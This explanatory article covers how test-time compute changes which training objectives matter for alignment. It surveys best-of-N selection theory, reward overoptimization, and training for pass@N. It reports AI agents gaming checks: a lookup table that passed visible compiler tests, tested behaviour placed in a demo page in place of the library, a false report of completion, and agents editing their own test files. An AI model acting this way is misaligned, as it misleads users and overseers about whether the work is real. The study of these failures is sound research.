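# How growing test-time compute budgets change which training objectives matter for alignment

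## What test-time compute is, and why it might move optimization out of training

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while working on a task. Training compute is the computation developers use beforehand to produce the model. For a decade, most progress in AI came from larger training runs. More recently, a growing share has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The amount of test-time compute can be very large. For example, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents at Anthropic that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

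The change matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because developers do much of that work during training. If a large part of the search for a good answer happens after training, the training objective may have less influence on the system's final output.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and training means adjusting these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next piece of text more accurately. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

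The second stage, post-training, makes the resulting base model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For matters of judgement, such as whether a reply is helpful, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For tasks with checkable results, it comes from a verifier, such as a set of unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics.

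The training objective is the quantity that these adjustments raise or lower. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, write the standard version as the average reward of a single answer minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the reference model answers "yes" to a certain question half the time and the model in training answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be zero if the model in training still answered "yes" half the time. The penalty discourages the model from drifting toward odd text that the reward model overrates.

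After post-training, the developer normally freezes the weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "train-then-infer". A frozen model can use anything in the current conversation, but the next user gets the same network. The prompt, the tools and the amount of computation can still vary.

### Ways of spending computation at use

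A model can use its compute budget for one long attempt, in which it explores and repairs its mistakes, or for several shorter attempts, which raise the chance that one succeeds. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the first serial and the second parallel. Most practical systems mix them. Several groups have had AI systems write a compiler for the language C (a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can execute), so this task shows the differences well.

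The simplest serial method is longer reasoning. Before writing any code, the model writes a chain of thought in which it lists the compiler's parts, identifies two that need to share information, and changes the plan. Users can often choose how much of this reasoning they pay for. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the strongest current models, begins with advice on which effort level to use.

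The simplest parallel method is best-of-N. The model writes N separate compilers, a program scores each one on a set of test files, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A related measure, pass@N, is the probability that at least one of the N attempts is correct. If one attempt in ten yields a working compiler and the attempts are independent, pass@10 is about 65%. Pass@N counts a success even if nobody can tell which compiler works, whereas best-of-N has to select one and can select the wrong one. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more samples. More computation then has to go into individual answers.

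Tree search uses compute both in parallel and serially. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used a search program called AIDE to run coding agents on *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks that includes a C compiler. Each node of AIDE's tree is a complete codebase. AIDE picks the most promising node, has an agent draft, debug or improve the code there, runs the tests on the result and adds it as a new node. The branches are parallel attempts, and the path from the root to any one codebase is serial work.

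A long agent run need not involve an outer search. A coding agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a file system and a command line. It writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and decides what to do next, for hours or days. Each loop is serial, but a team of agents can run many loops in parallel. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on one shared codebase at Anthropic. Each agent claimed a task by writing a "lock" file so that the others would leave it alone. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

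Carlini's account also shows where parallel work stops helping. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Progress resumed when Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, which left each agent different files to debug.

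### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Nearly all of these methods need a way to tell better work from worse. The proxy reward is the score a process optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that score should track. For the compiler, the proxy reward might be the share of 50 test programs it handles correctly, and the true reward might be how well it handles the programs people later write. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that does not improve the true reward.

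In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents a written specification and a visible set of tests, and withheld a second set that combined the same features in more realistic programs. In one AIDE run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

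Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, the agents built features that worked individually but failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores is therefore a broad measure of hacking, since it may partly reflect a lack of skill. The lookup table shows more clearly what selection can do.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours outputs that score higher on some measure. Reinforcement learning applies it by changing a model's weights, while AIDE applied it by choosing among codebases, without changing any weights during the run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly counts selection at inference among the settings in which a proxy can be optimized too far, and there is a mathematical theory of how far is too far. But AIDE could select the lookup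 table only because the model had written one, and the tendency to do so was in the weights before the search began.

### Three objectives in one run

Discussions of "the objective" of an AI system often conflate three things: the objective the developer trained the model on, the score that selects or steers its outputs during use, and the goal written in the instructions. In the SpecBench run, the training objective was whatever OpenAI had used months earlier, the selection score was the visible pass rate, and the goal in the instructions was a working compiler.

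An experiment at Microsoft comes close to separating the three. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. The instructions required a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page, and a correct library could pass them all. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve they could run the tests and see which failed, but they could not see the test code.

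Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that scored between 148 and 189. With access to the tests, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or unwritten. One run contained no library, and the agent still reported the job complete.

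| | Runs that bypassed the library, Claude Opus 4.7 | Runs that bypassed the library, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are not the goal | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, with looser instructions | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All three objectives seem to have influenced the agents' behaviour here. The behaviour appeared only when the agents could work against the tests. With the warning, one agent did not show it, but the other still did. The two agents behaved differently under identical instructions and tests, which points to their training or to the software that Microsoft wraps around each model. With three runs in each cell, these are only indications. Ma and colleagues leave open whether post-training is the cause, and they avoid the term "reward hacking" because the tests were sound. Under the broader definition used above,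 a near-perfect score for a missing library counts as reward hacking.

### The claim in a strong and a weaker form

The strong form of the claim is that optimization pressure moves from training to use, so training objectives matter less for alignment and developers should worry mainly about verifiers, search procedures and instructions. This view has some merit. The lookup table won through selection alone, and Carlini, who spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, warns that the verifier must be nearly perfect or the model "will solve the wrong problem".

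The amount of compute used in deployment is weaker evidence than it looks that optimization is moving out of training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that deployment compute for commercial frontier systems apparently already exceeds their total training compute. But the deployment figure includes every short reply to every user, and producing a billion replies involves almost no selection if none of them is compared with an alternative.

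There is also direct evidence against the strong form of the claim. Selection can only return answers that the trained model proposes, and training also teaches the model to use a long chain of thought well. The accuracy of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, rose with more reinforcement learning as well as with more time to think. SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, found that the choice of search method affected reward hacking less than the underlying model's capability did.

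The weaker form of the claim is that training still matters, but test-time compute changes which training objectives matter. Li and colleagues state it most clearly. Standard post-training raises the average reward of a single answer, while best-of-N returns the best of many answers and so depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. Suppose one model scores 6 on every attempt, and another scores 5 nine times in ten and 10 the tenth time. The first has the better average, 6 against 5.5. But if the user draws ten answers and keeps the best, the first still yields 6, while the second yields about 8.3 on average. A developer who trains for the average would prefer the first model, although the second is better for this use. The same reasoning applies to pre-training, where *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) plans the training budget and the later sampling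 budget together.

Rare outputs can also be a problem for alignment. An answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts hardly affects an average, but if the scorer ranks it above everything else, best-of-1,000 will return it about 63% of the time. That answer could be a brilliant solution or a lookup table, depending on the scorer and on how training shaped rare outputs as well as typical ones.

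### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Much of the argument depends on Ord's distinction between inference-at-deployment and inference-during-training. The first is computation a finished model performs on its users' tasks. The second is computation a model performs within the developer's training programme, for instance to generate thousands of solutions, the best of which become training data for the next model. Both can use the same methods, and Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that many techniques for finding good reasoning paths at deployment also serve to collect paths for training.

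AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how the second kind works. Its network estimated good moves and the likely winner from a board position. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better moves. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected, then repeated the cycle with the improved network for 40 days. The final system had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search its rating was 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Search at the time of use therefore added 2,130 points without changing the weights. The network's own rating was also largely due to search, because it had learned from the results of earlier searches during training.

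The boundary between training and test-time compute is not always clear in deployed systems. Some systems update a memory or part of their weights while in use, which Niu and colleagues class as test-time learning. A company may also store records of its customers' sessions and train on them later, in which case the improvement comes from training. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the results of the computation are used to update a model.

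If selected outputs are used to train the next model, the score used to select them becomes a training objective, whatever the developer calls it. The next model then learns from a compiler that relies on a lookup table as an example of success. Otherwise, the score affects only the task at hand, and the lookup table spoils only that compiler.

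## Theory: what selection by an imperfect score does to quality

A search like the one that selected SpecBench's lookup table can help or harm, depending on how many candidates it compares and how much the score differs from true quality among the top scorers. Most of the theory starts with best-of-N because it is simple enough to allow exact answers.

### How much pressure N samples apply

When a reward model scores a language model's answers to a question, the raw scores have arbitrary units, so theorists usually replace each one with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with a proxy score of 0.9 beats 90% of the answers the language model would give to that question. These proxy scores are spread evenly over the scale. Best-of-N still picks the same answer, because only the order of the scores matters.

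The winner of N independently drawn answers scores below x only if all N do, which happens with probability x^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winning score, N x^(N-1). This density is flat at N = 1, but at N = 1,000 the winner almost always comes from the top 1% of answers.

The usual measure of the pressure applied is the KL divergence between the distribution of winning answers and the model's own distribution. It is the average of log(N x^(N-1)) over the winners, or log N plus (N-1) times the average of log x. The average of log x is -1/N, so:

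KL = log N - (N-1)/N

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 nats at N = 10, 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 12.8 nats at N = 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats because the draws are independent. Later samples are no better than earlier ones, so the thousandth answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating the 999 before it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit, and the true divergence may be smaller when answers can tie.

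Quality grows even more slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection with a divergence of K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Even with a perfect scorer, the limit is about 3.4 standard deviations for the best of a thousand answers and 5.1 for the best of a million.

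The density never exceeds N, so best-of-N makes any given answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a model writes sabotaged code once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns such code at most once in a thousand uses, however highly the reward model rates it. The one-in-a-million rate comes from training, so a training objective that halves it also halves the once-in-a-thousand limit.

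### When more selection makes answers worse

An invented example shows how a rising score can hide falling quality. Let the true reward of an answer be x - 0.9x^20, where x is its proxy rank from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The true reward rises with the proxy up to about the 86th percentile, then falls steeply from 0.82 to 0.1 at the very top, where the answers have some feature that the reward model overrates.

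Averaging over the density N x^(N-1) gives an expected true reward of N/(N+1) - 0.9N/(N+20).

| Samples (N) | KL divergence, nats | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

Answer quality peaks at five samples. With 20, most of the benefit is gone, and with 100 the user would do better to take the first answer. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the answers were steadily improving.

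*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines this pattern as inference-time reward hacking. The definition applies to any selection method with a setting, such as N, that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value of the setting, called the hacking threshold, beyond which the expected true reward is lower while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. In the example, the threshold is N = 5.

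Their main theorem is that, as selection increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. They state it for best-of-N and several related methods, with any bounded true reward, but it is false in that generality. Suppose a few excellent answers sit at the top of the proxy ranking, so that the true reward at proxy quantile x is x - 0.9x^20 + 0.8x^2000. The expected true reward under best-of-N then rises to 0.66 at N = 5, falls to 0.25 at N = 200 and climbs to 0.77 at N = 10,000. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

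The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward has at most one turning point as proxy rank rises. The effect of increasing N is a weighted sum of the true reward's slopes at every rank, with weights that shift toward the top ranks as N grows. If the slope changes sign at most once, so does the sum.

With that restriction, the slopes at the two ends of the ranking determine which of four regimes applies:

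- **Monotonic improvement:** the true reward rises with the proxy at both ends, and more selection always helps.
- **Reward hacking:** the true reward rises at the bottom and falls at the top, so selection helps up to the threshold and then harms.
- **Reward grokking:** the true reward falls at the bottom and rises at the top, so selection harms at first and later helps.
- **Immediate decline:** the true reward falls at both ends, and the best choice is not to select at all.

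The restriction matters in practice. Expected reward in the three-term example rises at both ends, so the published rule would class it as monotonic improvement, although it drops by more than half in between. A developer who tests a scorer with up to 100 samples learns little about answers that appear once in 10,000 attempts, which can dominate when a customer pays for far more samples.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy, HedgeTune, that solves for the threshold directly. The developer collects a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and finds the setting at which a little more selection leaves the expected true reward unchanged. In the two-term example, this means solving 1/(N+1)^2 = 18/(N+20)^2, which gives N = 4.86, or 5 after rounding.

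Khalaf and colleagues also applied HedgeTune to soft best-of-N, a gentler method that draws N answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. A temperature setting controls how strongly the score counts. In one test, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking among the top scorers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft method gained about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N when N was roughly 50 or more.

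The method's weak point is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger reward model or an AI judge that would be too expensive for everyday use. This calibration can find an exploit only if the stronger model can detect it and the calibration set is large enough to include examples of it.

### Curves measured with real reward models

The sharp peak in the invented example comes from its formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the shape for actual reward models at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" score instead. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against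 each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

The two methods produced different curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gain in gold score over the original model, the fits were:

- best-of-N: R = d(α - βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets the later losses, and their values differ between the two methods. For both methods, β shrank as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimization. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

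The best-of-N formula implies a gentle decline past the peak. The gain returns to zero only when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at N = 100, then 1,000 samples would lose about 8% of the gain, and the whole gain would disappear only at around 5 million samples. For a reward model that fits this curve, sampling moderately past the peak does little harm. However, the formula describes an average over many prompts, and quality can fall severely on a few of them even when the average decline is mild.

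In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is a good measure within one method but not for comparing methods. A given number of nats of KL divergence at test time is therefore not equivalent to the same number in training.

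Over-optimization can also occur in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preference data. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the curve had half the error of a simple quadratic.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. If developers train the proxy on M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most:

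σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound rises with the divergence K until K reaches log(1 + 2pM), then stops because the comparisons contain too little information about which of the top answers is best. For best-of-N, the useful number of samples therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data also brings diminishing returns. If every compared answer were relevant to the prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the bound's maximum by only 37%.

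Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes them. It rules out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57%. A developer who multiplies test-time samples without changing the reward model should therefore expect the gains to stop.

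### Coverage, tails and a dispute about best-of-N

Selection also depends on how likely the model is to produce good answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient, which is the ratio of an ideal policy's probability of giving an answer to the model's, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the model gives that answer once in a thousand attempts, the coefficient is 1,000. A lower coefficient means better coverage. Training determines coverage, and some newer training objectives aim to improve it for best-of-N.

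Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the coverage coefficient divided by N, which reflects the chance that no good answer is among the samples. The second is the reward model's typical error multiplied by the square root of N, which reflects the chance that a bad but overrated answer wins. Because the first term shrinks with more samples and the second grows, there is a best N, which scales as the ratio of the coverage coefficient to the error, raised to the two-thirds power. Cutting the error to an eighth therefore makes the best N about four times as large.

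They also prove that in some cases best-of-N is worse than necessary even with a perfectly tuned N. Its shortfall can scale with the two-thirds power of the reward model's error, whereas the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to the error. For an error of 0.001, the shortfalls would be roughly 0.01 and 0.001. The gap arises because N controls both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the score.

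Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these jobs. It draws many answers and accepts one at random, with a probability that rises only linearly with the proxy score above a cutoff. A caution setting limits how much an extreme score can help any one answer. With that setting fixed, performance never drops below a guaranteed level, however many samples the developer adds.

In experiments with Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini, the reward model mattered more than the selection rule. On GSM8K, a school math benchmark, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with single answers, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error.

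*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes an earlier paper's conclusion that best-of-N is inferior, though Block worked on both. It replaces expected true reward with win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer to a comparison answer. It argues that numerical true rewards are often fictional, since developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers. Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can achieve.

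The two papers agree that best-of-N goes wrong when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler fix, which is to choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples instead of taking the highest scorer. If the fraction is the top 1%, no answer becomes much more than 100 times as likely as it was before selection, whether the developer draws a thousand samples or a million.

Which paper is the better guide depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Win rate counts an answer that is slightly worse than its rival and an answer that deletes the user's files as one loss each, while expected reward can penalize the deletion in proportion to its harm. Win rate suits everyday chat, where most failures are small. Expected reward is the safer measure for rare and severe failures, which are the main concern in alignment, and best-of-N looks worse by that measure.

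Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt, because the right degree depends on how a model's answers are distributed near the maximum proxy score. They call the tail "light" when high-scoring answers are very rare and "heavy" when many answers are near the maximum. (Elsewhere, these terms usually refer to how common extreme values are.) With a light tail, the method should pursue high scores aggressively, because a cautious rule would seldom select the few excellent answers. With a heavy tail, most answers already score well, so there is little left to gain and errors in the score matter more.

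Their method estimates the tail for each prompt from the top-scoring samples and relies on the score more when the tail is lighter. In tests with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, it generally reached higher true rewards than the cautious method of Huang and colleagues, without best-of-N's decline at large sample counts. The tail estimate is unreliable below about 50 samples. It also uses only the proxy scores, so if a single lookup table scored far above many genuine compilers, the method would estimate a light tail and rely on the score most.

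### Exact verifiers and the statement of the task

These results all concern scores that can be wrong, whereas a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include one. With such a checker, more sampling never makes the result worse. The error part of Huang and colleagues' bound disappears, and there is no hacking threshold.

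The selection pressure also stops growing once a valid proof turns up, because the checker gives every valid proof the same score. In this example, the KL divergence levels off at log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many samples follow. With a learned reward model, a higher score nearly always exists, so the search continues into the region where the model is least reliable.

The task as stated can still differ from the task as intended. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

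Suppose the model produces the empty-list trick once in a hundred attempts and a real sorting program once in ten thousand, and the system returns the first program with a valid proof. About 99% of the programs it returns will be tricks. Drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return a program, but doesn't change the share that are tricks. Only a better specification, or training that makes the trick less common, will lower that share.

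Gao and colleagues point out the same gap in their experiments, which measure the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Unit tests report exactly whether a program passes them, but a finite set of tests specifies only part of what a compiler should do. As verifiers improve, more of the alignment problem is specifying the right task.

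### Search with feedback, and agents

The logarithmic formula holds only when samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and many systems already depart from this by selecting in stages. A model can write ten versions of the first block of text, keep the best, then write ten continuations and keep the best of those. Ten such rounds use 100 samples and produce 14 nats of divergence, 1.4 per round. Ordinary best-of-N would need about 3.4 million samples to reach the same divergence. In practice the reduction in samples is smaller, partly because unfinished work is hard to score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* notes that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth of the samples.

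Unlike a procedure that draws N independent samples, an agent reads the result of each attempt and changes the next one. A four-digit lock shows how much this can matter. Someone who guesses at random needs about 10,000 tries on average, but if the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, 40 tries are always enough. A failing test that prints the expected output gives an agent similar feedback. The agent's second attempt then comes from a different distribution than its first, even though the model's weights have not changed, so the formula for N independent samples no longer applies.

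Feedback speeds up the search for both real solutions and exploits. It also removes the guarantee that a rare answer becomes at most N times as likely. A model that would almost never write a lookup table on its first attempt may do so regularly after fifty failed attempts to fix a compiler. Reinforcement learning is cumulative in a similar way. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, since each step started from the model produced by the previous one. This is an analogy, and nobody has shown that long agent runs follow the reinforcement-learning curve.

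The theorems still apply to agents in one common arrangement, where a developer starts N separate runs in isolated copies of a project and keeps the run with the highest score. Each run then counts as one answer, so the KL formula, the limit N places on rare outcomes and the hacking threshold all hold. The theorems do not cover what happens inside a run. Huang and colleagues leave open the problem of search with access to a true verifier. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimization worse, but they tested only single answers.

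Two further assumptions fail for agents that act in the world. One is that the scorer stays fixed. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. An agent with access to its own test files can raise its score by editing them, and agents have done comparable things with real scorers. The other assumption is that only the selected answer matters. This is true of essays, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a database by the time its run is rejected. If N runs act on live systems, the expected number of harmful actions grows in proportion to N, even if a perfect scorer discards every bad run.

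## Training experiments: objectives for one answer and objectives for the best of many

The number of answers a user will sample should affect how a developer trains the model. Since late 2024, several groups have trained models to improve the best of many answers instead of the average answer, and some now update a model's weights while it works on a single problem.

### Why the best objective depends on the budget

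Suppose the scores of model A's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and model B's with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. B is better on average and more consistent. On average, the best of N draws from a normal distribution is c_N standard deviations above the mean, where c_N is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred. A's best answer therefore scores c_N on average, and B's scores 0.5 + 0.5c_N. A's best answer scores higher than B's on average once c_N exceeds 1, which first happens at N = 4.

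| Answers drawn (N) | Best answer, A | Best answer, B | Worst answer, A | Worst answer, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 | -1.03 | -0.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.38 | -1.77 | -0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 | -2.51 | -0.75 |

A's wider spread also has a cost, because its worst answer in a hundred is far worse than B's.

Standard reinforcement learning can make a model more like B by narrowing its answers. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on short programming problems. On a separate set of problems, standard reinforcement learning lowered its pass@16 from 61.6% to 59.8%. Their alternative, inference-aware fine-tuning, includes the selection step in training. The model draws N answers, a verifier picks one, and the true reward of that answer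 determines the update. A version for problems whose answers can be checked exactly raised pass@16 to 67.1%.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the verifier used in training also affected what the model learned. Before this training, Gemma produced a correct answer within 32 attempts on 60.0% of the problems (pass@32), but a learned verifier picked a correct one on only 26.8% (best-of-32 accuracy). Training with exact checks to pick the winner raised pass@32 to 67.0%. Training with the learned verifier hardly changed pass@32, but it raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8%, more than the exact checks did. Chow and colleagues suggest that training with the learned verifier made the model robust to the verifier's errors instead of widening its range of correct answers.

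That result is encouraging for alignment. The developer kept an imperfect verifier, and training adapted the model so that the verifier misled users less often. The method worked because the true reward was available during training, which is easy to arrange for math problems but hard for matters of judgement. The accuracy of single answers also rose, from 22% to 26%.

### Re-weighting problems by how much they matter

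Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive the change in training from the formula for pass@N. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability

pass@N = 1 - (1 - p)^N

Standard reinforcement learning treats a small increase in p as equally valuable on every problem. To train for pass@N, a developer multiplies each update by the amount that a small increase in p would raise pass@N, which is the derivative of the formula:

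N(1 - p)^(N-1)

The second part of this expression is the probability that the other N-1 attempts all fail. An attempt matters only in that case, because otherwise the user already has a correct answer. At N = 16, the factor is about 7.4 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. At this N, problems with a success rate above about 17% count for less than in standard training.

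Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, needs a slightly different factor because it maximizes the logarithm of the probability. That factor, Np(1-p)^(N-1) divided by pass@N, is the chance that exactly one attempt succeeds given that at least one does, so it never exceeds 1. Chow and colleagues use the same expression in a method that learns only from correct answers.

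For best-of-N with graded scores, the factor is N x^(N-1), where x is again the answer's proxy rank. This is the same expression as the density of winning scores. At N = 16, the factor is 13.8 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.0005 for a median answer, so the model learns almost entirely from the answers the scorer ranks highest.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the pass@N version on MATH with supervised fine-tuning. All the models shared two initial passes of ordinary training, then continued with different objectives.

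| Training objective | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% (1.6) | 29.6% (2.0) | 46.3% (2.2) | 59.8% (2.2) |
| Pass@4 | 15.2% (1.6) | 30.5% (2.1) | 49.2% (2.2) | 63.8% (2.1) |
| Pass@16 | 14.5% (1.6) | 30.1% (2.1) | 50.9% (2.2) | 66.2% (2.1) |
| Pass@64 | 13.5% (1.5) | 28.5% (2.0) | 49.4% (2.2) | 67.6% (2.1) |

At each budget, the model trained for that budget did best. Standard errors are in brackets. If the errors are independent, the 7.8-point gain at 64 attempts is about 2.6 combined standard errors, and the 2.3-point loss at one attempt is about one. The evidence for the gain is therefore stronger than the evidence for the loss.

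In this test, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, learned to write final answers without any reasoning. Current models reason at length and solve most such problems at the first attempt, so the factor would be close to zero. A developer would need much harder problems to learn anything from this objective.

Results with other methods were mixed. In reinforcement learning, training with an objective for 16 attempts raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. Majority voting returns the most common answer, so useful updates help a correct answer overtake the most common wrong answer. Supervised training for voting gained about two points at 64 votes, which is roughly one standard error.

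A protein-design experiment showed that training for the best answer can also improve the average one. The reward had a modest peak that was easy to reach and a higher one beyond a region of poor designs. Standard reinforcement learning settled on the modest peak and scored 3.2 on single designs. Training for the best of eight found the higher peak and scored 9.8. A second protein task showed the usual trade-off, with training for the best of four lowering the single-design score from 7.3 to 5.8 but raising the best-of-32 score from 8.9 to 9.9.

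Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that the updates become noisier as N grows and that, for complex agents, there may be no formula linking the probability of one answer to the result of the whole search. Their method therefore suits a fixed number of separate attempts better than a week of work by a team of agents.

### When training can afford fewer samples than use

Training for the best of N normally requires drawing about N answers to every training prompt. With 10,000 prompts and N = 512, one pass through the prompts takes more than five million answers, but a user with one important question can easily generate 512. Li and colleagues call this a budget mismatch and ask whether a developer can train for a large N with a much smaller number of samples, m.

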